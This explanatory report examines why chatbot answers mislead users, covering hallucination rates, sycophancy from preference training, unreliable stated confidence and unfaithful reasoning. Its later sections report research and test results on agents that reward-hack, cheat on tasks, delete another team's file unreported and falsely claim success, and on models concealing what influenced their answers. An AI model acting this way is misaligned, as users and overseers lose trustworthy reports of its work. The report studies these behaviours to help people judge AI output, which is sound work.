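
This rate is a model's wrong guesses as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The lowest rates in the current table are 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

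Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy in the table, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two means that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate must be about 12/21, or 57%, which means it guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer.

Users cannot tell from the rate how much to trust an answer they have received. In the table below, model P's figures are roughly those of Fable 5.2, with partial answers counted as declined. Models Q and R are invented.

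| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Q | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 13% |
| R | 5 | 4 | 91 | 4% | 44% |

P and Q have very different hallucination rates, but their answers are equally likely to be right, and P answers about twice as many questions. R has the lowest rate because it declines almost every question, yet nearly half of the answers it does give are wrong. A model can have a low rate without being large or well informed. In an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis table, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

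Accuracy has risen quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In a later edition, the highest accuracy was 57%, for GPT-5.5. The present 79% was measured on harder questions, because the October 2026 revision removed those that had become too easy. Because the questions are hard, the 12% does not show how often Fable 5.2 is wrong in everyday use, where many questions are easier and the chatbot can often search the web.

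Even a low error rate can make a long answer likely to contain a mistake. If an answer makes 20 separate claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. A user who needs one figure from the answer needs to check only that figure, while someone who plans to forward the whole text needs to check all 20 claims.

### Uneven competence

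A language model that does a hard task well may still fail at an easier one of the same kind, which people usually don't expect of a person. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of separate letters, so it can struggle to count letters, a trivial task for a child, even though it can write a good essay.

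Current models mostly no longer make mistakes like this, but their abilities remain uneven. In November, the report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the regular work of Epoch AI, the research group that published it. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high place on such an index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job to a professional standard.

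*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in the previous round, in October, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that called for judgement. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The two leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

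The same GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Such contrasts may arise partly because developers can train a model most easily on tasks that software can mark. Software can check whether a proof or a program is correct, but a judgment about which finding in a report matters most is much harder to mark. A similar gap appears in paid work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of freelance projects, up from a best of 2.5% when the test began.

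Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of the newest models "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That may fairly describe expert work with Fable 5.2, but the model still got about 12% of Artificial Analysis' questions about obscure facts wrong. The claim also does not cover the cheaper or older models that many people use.

A chatbot's text is equally polished whether or not the task suits the model. The best evidence of whether it does is the product's record on tasks of the same kind where the user could check the answers. A month of perfect spelling corrections is little evidence that a chatbot can judge which clause in a contract matters most. In a long piece of work, it is worth checking the choices that everything else depends on, such as the output limit in Astra's experiment, before the details.

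### Outdated or missing information

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training data ends. If a tax threshold changes later, an answer from the weights alone may give the old figure, usually without a date. A search can bring the new figure into the context, so the training cutoff alone does not show whether an answer is outdated. Lin makes this point about publishers' policies that warn authors of language models' incomplete knowledge. It is more useful to ask whether the system retrieved current information and how somebody verified the main claims.

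Search introduces its own errors. The model needs some knowledge of the subject to write a suitable search request. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", a software term. A model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" and get irrelevant results. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing conclusive, a model trained under the usual scoring still has an incentive to guess. Searching also doesn't fix mistakes in counting or arithmetic.

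Often the missing information is about the user. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about "phones", meaning landlines, and gets a reply about mobile phones. The reply may be true but still wrong for that person. Similarly, advice about a medicine can be sound in general but dangerous for someone who takes another drug and has not mentioned it. The user cannot tell from the answer that anything is missing, because it reads like a complete reply to the question as asked.

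Users can do more about this cause than about most of the others. They can state the country, the date and any relevant circumstances, paste in the letter or contract, and ask what further facts would change the answer. For anything that changes over time, they can tell the chatbot to search, and then check the date on the page themselves. These steps improve the context, but the model can still misread it.

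### Different answers to the same question

Because chatbots usually sample each token at random, the same question can produce a right answer in one conversation and a wrong one in the next. The data company Toloka measured this in *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* by running each of a set of business tasks five times. Fable 5 did best, succeeding in all five runs on 57.8% of tasks. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each run would pass all five about 59% of the time, so a product can look dependable in a single trial and still fail fairly often in regular use.

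Changes of wording can have the same effect. Kalai and colleagues note that some models can get an unusual version of a question wrong, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. If a question reveals the user's opinion, the answer can also shift towards it, which is a form of sycophancy.

A user normally sees only one of the possible answers. Asking again can expose a guess, and researchers use disagreement between a model's answers to detect hallucinations. The three birthdays are a clear case, since at most one could be right. The second attempt should be in a new conversation with any memory feature turned off, because otherwise the first answer is part of the context and can influence the second.

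Consistent answers are weaker evidence that a chatbot is right than inconsistent answers are that it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot is asked 100 questions three times each, and it answers 80 correctly every time and gets the other 20 wrong. If 5 of the wrong answers also repeat across all three runs, then 85 answers are consistent and about 6% of those are wrong. If the errors have a fixed cause, such as a false claim in the training text, perhaps 15 of the 20 repeat. Then 95 answers are consistent and about 16% of them are wrong, which is hardly better than the original 20%. Repeating a question is therefore a good way to catch invented details but a poor way to catch widespread misconceptions.

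### Citations that do not support the claim

Chatbots can fabricate references, which make an answer look checked. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, and all were wrong.

Web search makes it more likely that a cited page exists, but the page may not support the sentence beside the link. The model writes that sentence using everything in its context and its weights, and nothing guarantees that the sentence matches the page. The model may drop a condition, merge two sources or attach the link to a claim that came from its weights. Artificial Analysis treats such errors as serious in its version of a legal work test by the company Harvey. Graders check each document a model writes against its source documents, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets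 every other criterion.

Figures for ordinary chatbot use are less precise. According to Voronoi, tests by the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases evaluated. The tests are about a year old, so current products may do better. The figure also includes misrepresentation other than faulty citations, so it is not the share of links that fail.

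Good and bad citations look the same until someone opens them. Opening the page and looking for the specific number, name or condition is usually quicker than researching the question independently, so checking is worthwhile more often. In the restaurant example, replacing the two-minute phone call with half a minute on the restaurant's own page would raise the break-even confidence from 90% to 97.5%. However, the check depends on the page being accurate, and a page that is out of date can appear to confirm an outdated answer.

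### What lasts and what changes with each release

A message for the public has to stay true when chatbots are updated, so it should be based on the points in the middle column below and use those in the right column only as examples, with dates.

| Factor | Likely to last | Changes with releases |
|---|---|---|
| Question and model's knowledge | Obscure details are riskier than well-known facts, and competence is uneven | Which facts and tasks cause errors |
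| Context | The model cannot use facts about the user that nobody has supplied | Search, memory and the end date of the training data |
| Tendency to guess | A guess can look like a well-founded answer | How often each model guesses |
| Wording | Fluent text is weak evidence of accuracy | Style, and how often the chatbot expresses doubt |
| Check and cost of error | Higher stakes and cheaper checks favour checking | How easily a user can open and compare sources |

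Some of the left-hand factors are more likely to change than others. Better training could strengthen the link between wording and accuracy, and wide use of the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose might lead models to answer "I don't know" more often. The user's stakes do not depend on the model.

Specific weaknesses make poor lessons because they can disappear quickly. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company as DeepSeek-V3, counts letters reliably by spelling out the word first. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

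New versions can also get worse at particular tasks. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software code because it was more likely to leave out key facts. It still scored higher on the firm's overall index. A person who relied on the older version for such questions would have needed to test the new one before relying on it as much.

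## The expert model: why agreement, self-explanations and reports of finished work mislead

Fluent wording is weak evidence of accuracy, so users look for other signs that an answer is right. The chatbot may agree with what they already thought, stand by its answer when challenged, say how sure it is, explain its reasoning or report that it has finished a task. Each of these would be decent evidence if it came from a careful colleague.

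The value of a signal depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones:

odds of being right after the signal = odds before × (share of right answers with the signal / share of wrong answers with it)

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are right, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If a signal accompanies 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, seeing it triples those odds to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance. If it accompanies 90% of both, the chance stays at 80%. Training can make a useful signal useless by rewarding it whether or not the answer is right.

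### How training on approval rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Much of it probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a chatbot for the kind of response that raters choose when they compare two. Sharma et al. (2024), as summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), found in Anthropic's comparison data that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that sycophancy often increases after this stage of training, even though developers add it to make models behave better.

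A small bias among raters can have a large effect. Suppose that when two responses are equally accurate, raters pick the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. When two responses agree with the user equally, raters pick the more accurate one only 55% of the time, because the facts are hard to check. The usual model of such choices gives a reward of ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.405, for agreeing and ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.201, for accuracy. If the two rewards add, a response that endorses a false belief gets a reward about 0.205 higher than one that corrects it.

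In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(difference in reward/β), where β sets how strongly a penalty holds the model near its starting point. With β at 0.1, the odds of endorsing the false belief rise almost eightfold. A model that endorsed it 20% of the time before this training would endorse it about 66% of the time afterward. If raters could check the facts and picked the accurate response 90% of the time, the same training would almost eliminate the endorsements. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on questions whose answers raters find hard to judge, and users probably have trouble judging many of the same answers.

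Replacing the raters does not necessarily solve the problem. Developers also build preference data from the responses of existing "teacher" models, and sycophancy can pass to the new model this way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this using two teachers and the training process of OLMo 3, an open model. The new model's rate of sycophantic agreement correlated strongly with the ratio between the teachers' rates, even though none of the examples contained explicit sycophancy. Filtering out suspect examples worked only if it removed a large part of the data.

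### Agreement with a stated opinion

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) investigated where a user's opinion takes effect inside models. The opinion enters the model's processing early and biases how the model then retrieves an answer. A small set of attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, carries the opinion. Switching these heads off reduced sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact, which suggests that the models often still hold the right answer. Users have a better chance of getting that answer if their question doesn't reveal an opinion. Softening the opinion may not help much, because the same heads carried it however it was phrased.

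Suppose a user asks a chatbot about many claims, half of them true. When the user asks neutrally, the chatbot endorses 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so its endorsements are right 90% of the time. When the user first says that they believe the claim, the chatbot endorses 98% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, so its endorsements are right only 71% of the time (98 in 138). But its rejections become more reliable, which gives the user good reason to take them seriously. It now rejects 2% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, so its rejections are right 97% of the time, up from 90% when the user asked neutrally.

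Those percentages are invented, and real rates depend heavily on the test. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites medical tests by Chen et al. (2025) in which models complied with illogical requests up to 100% of the time. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, lists a sycophancy score of 17.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November 2026. The tests differ, so comparing this score with the medical figure cannot show whether sycophancy has fallen. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) criticises the field for measuring sycophancy inconsistently. Some researchers count conformity to a user's biases, others susceptibility to deceptive prompts, and others search results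 that favour the view in the query.

Product features may also affect how readily a chatbot agrees with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites one paper reporting that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, and another reporting that interaction context often increases sycophancy. If so, a chatbot's agreement deserves less weight late in a long conversation, or when it has a memory of the user's views, than in a new conversation without that memory.

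### "Are you sure?"

A user who doubts an answer may ask whether the chatbot is sure. The question becomes part of the context for the next reply. It contains no new facts but suggests that the user is dissatisfied, so a likely reply is an apology with a different answer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* lists four papers from 2024 and 2025 in which models shifted their stance under argumentative pressure.

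The harm comes from treating the second answer as a correction. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and "are you sure?" makes it abandon 20 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. If it corrects 6 of those 10 wrong answers, a user who always accepts the final answer ends up with 66 right answers instead of 80.

The same reversals are of some use in deciding which answers to check. The chatbot was initially right on 20 of the 30 answers it abandoned (67%) and on 60 of the 70 it kept (86%). If a check means a loss of 3 units and a missed error a loss of 12, as in the earlier example, checking is worthwhile below 75% confidence. The user should therefore look up the 30 abandoned answers and leave the other 70. The total loss is then 210 units, with 90 from the checks and 120 from the 10 errors that remain. That is less than the 240 lost by checking nothing, but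 far more than the 126 lost by user B, who had some sense of which answers were risky.

A more specific question, such as "Which court does that deadline apply to, and where is the rule?", is likely to work better than "are you sure?" The user can look up what the chatbot cites, and the question doesn't suggest that the answer should change.

### Why stated confidence is unreliable

When a chatbot writes "I'm 95% certain", it is producing the figure token by token like any other text, not directly measuring its certainty. The probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers may have influenced the figure, but so may common phrasing in the training text and raters who preferred confident answers.

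*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes experiments in which Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and four chatbots to estimate their scores before and after several tasks, including answering trivia questions, predicting American football games and Oscar winners, and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both people and chatbots tended to overestimate their scores beforehand. People adjusted their estimates afterwards, so someone who predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically revise the estimate to about 16. The chatbots did not adjust, and if anything became more overconfident. In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than 1 on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

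The researchers collected their data over two years from successive versions of the products, so the pattern was not limited to one release. But all of those versions are now old, and the tasks were unlike most everyday questions. Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, expected that a chatbot asked for London's population would search the web, answer perfectly and give well-calibrated confidence. The estimates of total scores also measure calibration rather than discrimination, so a chatbot could badly overestimate its total and still express more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

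GPT-4's good calibration before reinforcement learning suggests that a model's internal probabilities carry more information than its prose. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, these probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people who read the answers did.

Internal probabilities are also limited because they measure how likely a piece of text is, which is not quite the same as how likely it is to be true. If a model divides its probability between "12 March" and "March 12", each answer looks doubtful even though both give the same date. Conversely, a misconception that is common in the training text can have a very high probability. Software can correct the first problem by grouping equivalent answers, but grouping does not correct the second.

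### Explanations that leave out what mattered

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before the answer. The user may see all of it, a summary or nothing. If the user later asks "why did you say that?", the model generates a new explanation. Neither the reasoning nor the explanation is a record of the computation that produced the answer, and either can leave out something that influenced it.

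To test for omissions, researchers add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question and look for cases where the model gives the hinted answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used 498 questions, 12 models with public weights, and six types of hint, including a sycophantic one and one about how a grader would mark the answer. The models gave the hinted wrong answer in 10,506 cases, and in 55.4% of these the reasoning and the answer shown to the user diverged. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A low rate does not show that a model discloses the hint, because the two texts also match when both leave it out.

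The figure has another weakness. The study counted a case as influenced whenever the answer matched the hint, but a model that would have got the question wrong anyway will sometimes pick the hinted option by chance. With four options, a model choosing at random among the three wrong ones would pick the hinted one a third of the time. In those cases the hint didn't influence the answer, so the model had no influence to disclose.

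*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) intervened more directly, by inserting a reason into the model's reasoning. One insertion was an instruction to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Another gave hatred of humans as the reason. The inserted text influenced the answers, but the models did not disclose this. The cause is unusually clear because the researchers wrote it, but the situation is artificial, since users rarely have anyone tampering with the reasoning halfway through.

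Researchers disagree about what an honest account must contain. *Lie to Me* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it treats the hint as a reason for the answer, rather than just mentioning it. Three other language models judged this from at most 4,000 characters of reasoning per case, so they may have missed admissions elsewhere in longer passages. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It studied cases where small models switched to an answer after being told that "a Stanford professor" favoured it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. In that case, no single sentence would be false, but the reader still couldn't tell that the hint had changed the answer.

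This dispute matters more to developers who monitor models than to someone asking about a lease. Whichever side is right, an explanation that doesn't mention the user's opinion is poor evidence that the opinion had no effect.

### Why a system may claim success

Chatbots increasingly act as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with software, such as editing files, searching the web or filling in forms. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that an automatic grader can score. An agent can sometimes earn a reward by passing the grader's check without achieving what the check was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might change the tests.

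The incentive resembles the one that makes models guess, because an honest report of failure scores zero, just as "I don't know" does on most tests. Suppose a grader gives one point for work that passes its check and nothing for a shortcut it catches. A shortcut then scores higher on average whenever it is more likely to escape detection than honest work is to pass. On an easy task, where honest work passes 90% of the time, catching 20% of shortcuts is enough to make honest work score higher. On a hard task, where honest work passes 20% of the time, the shortcut still scores higher even if the grader catches 70% of them, by 0.3 to 0.2. False claims of success are therefore most likely on tasks that are hard to do and hard to check. Subtracting a point for each shortcut caught would reverse the result on the hard task, because the shortcut would then average 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4.

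An agent could take shortcuts simply because they worked in training. It could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

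They separated the two by changing what the model treats as true about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained the first copy further on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version from late in the run, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%, a gap of 78 percentage points. With an early version, the first copy broke it 40% of the time and the second 24%, a gap of 16 points.

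This is strong evidence that a model's behaviour can come to depend on its beliefs about what a grader rewards, because the copies differed only in their documents. It does not show how often a finished product misleads people. These versions of o3 never went on sale, the researchers designed the task to force a choice, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Højmark and colleagues note that the tendency can depend on context. A model might reason about graders when a task resembles its training exercises, but follow rougher rules in ordinary conversation about how to please the user.

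### How often agents cheat or misreport

Cheating rates differ greatly between current models. In December 2026, Gray Swan published the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

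These figures count cheating rather than false reports, and they depend on the instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. A low cheating rate in one set of scenarios therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) also warns that human inspectors and AI judges can miss cheating or see it where there is none. It instead plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes them.

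OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most direct measurements of false reports. In one test, OpenAI looked for misleading final messages after coding tasks, such as claims that the model had completed or verified something when it had not. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced them four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the task needed a web search but the search tool was broken, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it, so the ratios show improvement between the models, not how often false reports occur in everyday use.

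A simulation closer to normal use replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. An automatic monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for minor misbehaviour on 13.6% of them, down from 19.5% for Sol. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as examples of minor misbehaviour, but the category includes other things, so the share of false reports is unknown. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for more serious misbehaviour on only 0.06% of tasks.

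Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a weak check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which five leading models all took forbidden shortcuts on computer security tasks. When asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

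Evidence from outside the laboratory is mainly anecdotal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An automatic labeler classified 9.1% of them as involving sycophancy and 6.0% as involving reward hacking, and rated about four in five as causing minor harm or none. The reports are unverified and come largely from sites popular with programmers, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. The complaints show that ordinary users run into these problems, but not how often.

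### Signals that still help

A signal remains useful when training does little to reward a model for producing it falsely, or when something other than the model produces it.

Admitted doubt often meets the first condition, because raters and test scores tend to favour confident answers. Suppose a chatbot expresses doubt about 5% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of 80 right and 20 wrong answers, 4 right and 6 wrong ones come with doubt, so a doubtful answer is wrong 60% of the time and worth checking. The other 90 answers are right 84% of the time, hardly better than the original 80%, so a lack of doubt is little reason for extra trust. Cash suggests asking chatbots how confident they are, because an admission of low confidence is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. But the doubt has to be specific. If a product adds "consult a professional" to every medical answer,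 users can't tell from it which ones are wrong. An agent's report that it could not open a file or finish a step deserves similar attention.

A chatbot's explanation is still useful as an argument, even if it is an unreliable account of how the model reached its answer. A user can check it by redoing the sum, reading the quoted clause or seeing whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If a chatbot says that a tenant must give two months' notice because of clause 14, and clause 14 of the lease does set that period, it doesn't matter how the model reached that answer.

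The best evidence of finished work is the result itself, such as the message in the sent folder, the booking on the airline's own site or the total recalculated in the spreadsheet. When the result is too long to check in full, the user can check a few items at random. If an agent claims to have read 200 invoices but skipped 40, a random sample of ten will include at least one skipped invoice about 90% of the time. The user should choose the sample, since examples the agent offers may be the ones it handled properly.

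Signals from the same conversation also overlap. Agreement, a confident tone and a neat explanation can all follow from one early mistake. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right and each signal alone would triple the odds, treating the three as independent raises that chance to 99%. If they all repeat the same information, the correct figure is 92%. With a break-even level of 95%, a user who relied on the 99% figure would skip a worthwhile check.

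## What non-experts believe about how chatbots work

After building an expert model, researchers using the mental models method study what the audience believes. For chatbots, the evidence on these beliefs is patchy. In one national survey, researchers asked Americans how a chatbot produces an answer. Others have interviewed users, tested students or searched conversation logs for mistaken expectations.

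### The Searchlight survey

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US policy group, and the pollster Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. They published the full dataset, which the education researcher Punya Mishra then reanalysed. The table gives the results that Mishra (2026) reports in *How do people think AI works?*

| Question | Correct answer | Main wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
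| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What does it do when someone asks a question? | Guesses the next words from learned patterns: 28% | Looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%; follows a script of prewritten responses: 21%; a human writes each answer: 6% |
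| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

Most people know what chatbots are for, but far fewer know how they work, and their beliefs are also inconsistent. Since 39% correctly answered the question about how chatbots learn and only 28% the question about how they produce answers, at least 11% of adults know that the model learned from text but do not think it predicts words. Many of them may imagine that it stored the text to look up later.

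Regular users did no better on the question of how a chatbot answers. Only 27% of them chose next-word prediction, and 44% chose the database answer. An answer looks the same to the user whether the software looked it up or generated it, so this result is not very surprising. Frequent users did do better on how AI learns. They did slightly worse than non-users on the meaning of "hallucination" (49% against 52%), but that gap is probably noise, since the survey's margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample and about twice that for comparing users with non-users.

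*GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) surveyed 568 US undergraduates and found that those who used chatbots more often scored slightly higher on a 14-question test about generative AI. The researchers recruited the students in March and May 2024, partly from two classes at a large public university and partly online, and 44% of them studied computer science. The students also rated how likely a chatbot was to respond correctly to each of 17 prompts, and the researchers compared these ratings with how three chatbots had done.

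Most students overestimated the chatbots more often than they underestimated them. Each extra point on the knowledge scale was associated with 6.35 percentage points less overestimation. Each step up in frequency of use was associated with 0.10 points more knowledge, but among students with equal knowledge, it was also associated with 1.27 percentage points more overestimation. The net difference is about 0.6 percentage points more overestimation per step (1.27 − 0.10 × 6.35), so frequent users knew a little more about chatbots but judged their abilities no better.

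No national survey outside the United States appears to have included Searchlight's question, so evidence from other countries comes mainly from interviews and small online samples. Newer American polls mostly cover use, trust and attitudes. The National AI Opinion Monitor, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, surveyed Americans three times between October 2024 and August 2026 about how they use and understand AI. Repeated surveys like these could show whether the database belief fades as people gain experience.

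### What the survey question can and cannot show

The four answers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "don't know", so some respondents must have guessed, and the 45% may include some of them. If those with no idea picked at random, each option would have received an equal share of them. Only 6% chose the human writer, so at most 24% of respondents can have guessed this way. Even if that many did, 39% would believe the database answer and 22% the next-word prediction answer. But people who don't know may also pick whichever answer sounds most plausible, and the survey results don't distinguish them from people with a firm belief. The five-point scale from the radon research would be better for this.

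A more serious difficulty is that many chatbots now do look things up. Lin describes GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. "Looking up the answer in a database" explains much of why such a system answers correctly, but the description is still wrong in one important respect, because the model writes the reply and can misstate what it found. Respondents who had watched a chatbot search the web may have chosen the database option because it was the closest description available.

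Some people also have trouble telling search results from AI-generated text. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 10% of adults were not sure whether they ever read the AI summaries above search results.

The "correct" answer, that a chatbot guesses the next word, describes how the model produces text but leaves out the later training on human preferences, the context and the tools. Someone who knew all this might reject the answer because of the word "guessing", while someone who had heard that chatbots are "just autocomplete" might choose it and wrongly conclude that they cannot answer a hard question. The 28% therefore cannot be read as the share of adults who have a good understanding of how chatbots work.

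The decision to check an answer depends more on what people expect when the chatbot lacks the information. It may invent a plausible answer, but someone who thinks of it as a database may expect it to return no result, as a library catalogue does when it has no entry for a book. The hallucination question comes closest to measuring this expectation, but it tests vocabulary. Mishra treats the 51% as the share of the public who understand that AI makes things up, but a person can know this without knowing the technical word for it. The 21% who chose "images in its mind" were probably working out an unfamiliar term from its everyday meaning.

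Answer keys also go out of date. Rismanchian and colleagues asked students how likely a chatbot was to list five words that each contain two a's, and 84% said "very likely". That was an overestimate in March 2024, when the chatbots often failed. Current models rarely have trouble with such tasks, so a student who gave the same answer today would probably be right without having learned anything. Another of their questions is still relevant because people still need to know whether an answer draws on current information. Of the students who mainly used ChatGPT-3.5, 44% thought it was likely to name the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl correctly, although that version had no web access and its training data ended before the game.

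### Experts have folk theories too

A folk theory is an informal explanation that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to use it. Lin stresses that the term describes a kind of explanation, regardless of the education of the person who gives it. Researchers, journalists and policymakers hold folk theories about language models alongside their technical knowledge. Many of these theories began as reasonable points about one feature of the models. "Stochastic parrots", for example, came from a broad critique of the scale, data and social harms of language models, and later became a general claim about what the models are. Lin sorts the common errors into six groups, each containing some truth.

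| Misconception | What is true in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A language model is just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token | Later training and tools change what the product can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | It learns patterns from a very large body of text | Prompts and settings affect how typical the output is |
| It copies its training text | It sometimes reproduces passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
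| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use | The context and separate storage can carry information forward |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | Training changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skills |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks well but lacks a human body and experience | Skill at a task is a separate matter from having beliefs or wishes |

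Lin finds traces of all but the fifth in the AI policies of academic publishers and psychology associations. Two of these policies base rules for authors on the disputed claim that language models cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking". Lin would instead ask how reliably a particular system does a particular task. One system that retrieves and combines scientific papers answered questions about the literature with 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had full internet access and up to a week.

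Research on lay beliefs also contains folk theories. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by the news and technology research centre CNTI, corrects its interviewees by stating that chatbots answer from "patterns and algorithms" and not from reasoning. It adds that false statements are mathematically inevitable, which Kalai and colleagues dispute because a model can decline to answer. *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) says that chatbots use earlier conversations to keep improving their conversational abilities, but a model's weights do not change as people talk to it.

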